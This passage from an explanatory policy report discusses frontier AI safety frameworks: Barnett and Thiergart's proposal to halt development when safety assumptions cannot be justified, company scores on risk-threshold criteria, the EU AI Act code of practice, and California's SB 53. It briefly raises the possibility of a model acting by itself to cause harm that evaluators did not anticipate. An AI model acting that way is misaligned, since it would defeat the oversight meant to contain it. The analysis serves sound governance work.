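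Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that development should stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. They think the assumptions about human misuse may be justifiable, because evaluators can consult people who understand attackers. They see no current way to justify several of the assumptions about AI acting by itself, because a model might find ways to cause harm that people would not think of. Taken literally, their rule would halt work on advanced models now, whatever the test results. In terms of the threshold, it applies one of the most drastic measures available at a low probability of danger. People who believe the loss could be catastrophic may accept that, and others can still support the first half of the proposal, publishing the assumptions, because it takes little effort.

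Developers' current policies do not give outsiders enough detail to apply the threshold rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, and every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Companies used words such as "severe" without defining them and wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause. The highest overall score was 34 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 54 percent, so better policies were feasible. The scores cover written policies, and a company may act more carefully than its policy requires.

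Developers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its code of practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. The code also expects evaluations to be reproducible, to be sound under test conditions, and to produce results that carry over to the real world. A saturated question set can still meet the first two expectations. To meet the third, a developer needs evidence from outside the test, such as a trial with people or a realistic simulated attack, and that evidence is still scarce in biology.

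California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. What would count as a violation is unclear, especially when the framework is vague. A company that promised only to "consider" a pause would be hard to fine for not pausing, so companies have a reason to keep their promises vague unless regulators require specific ones.
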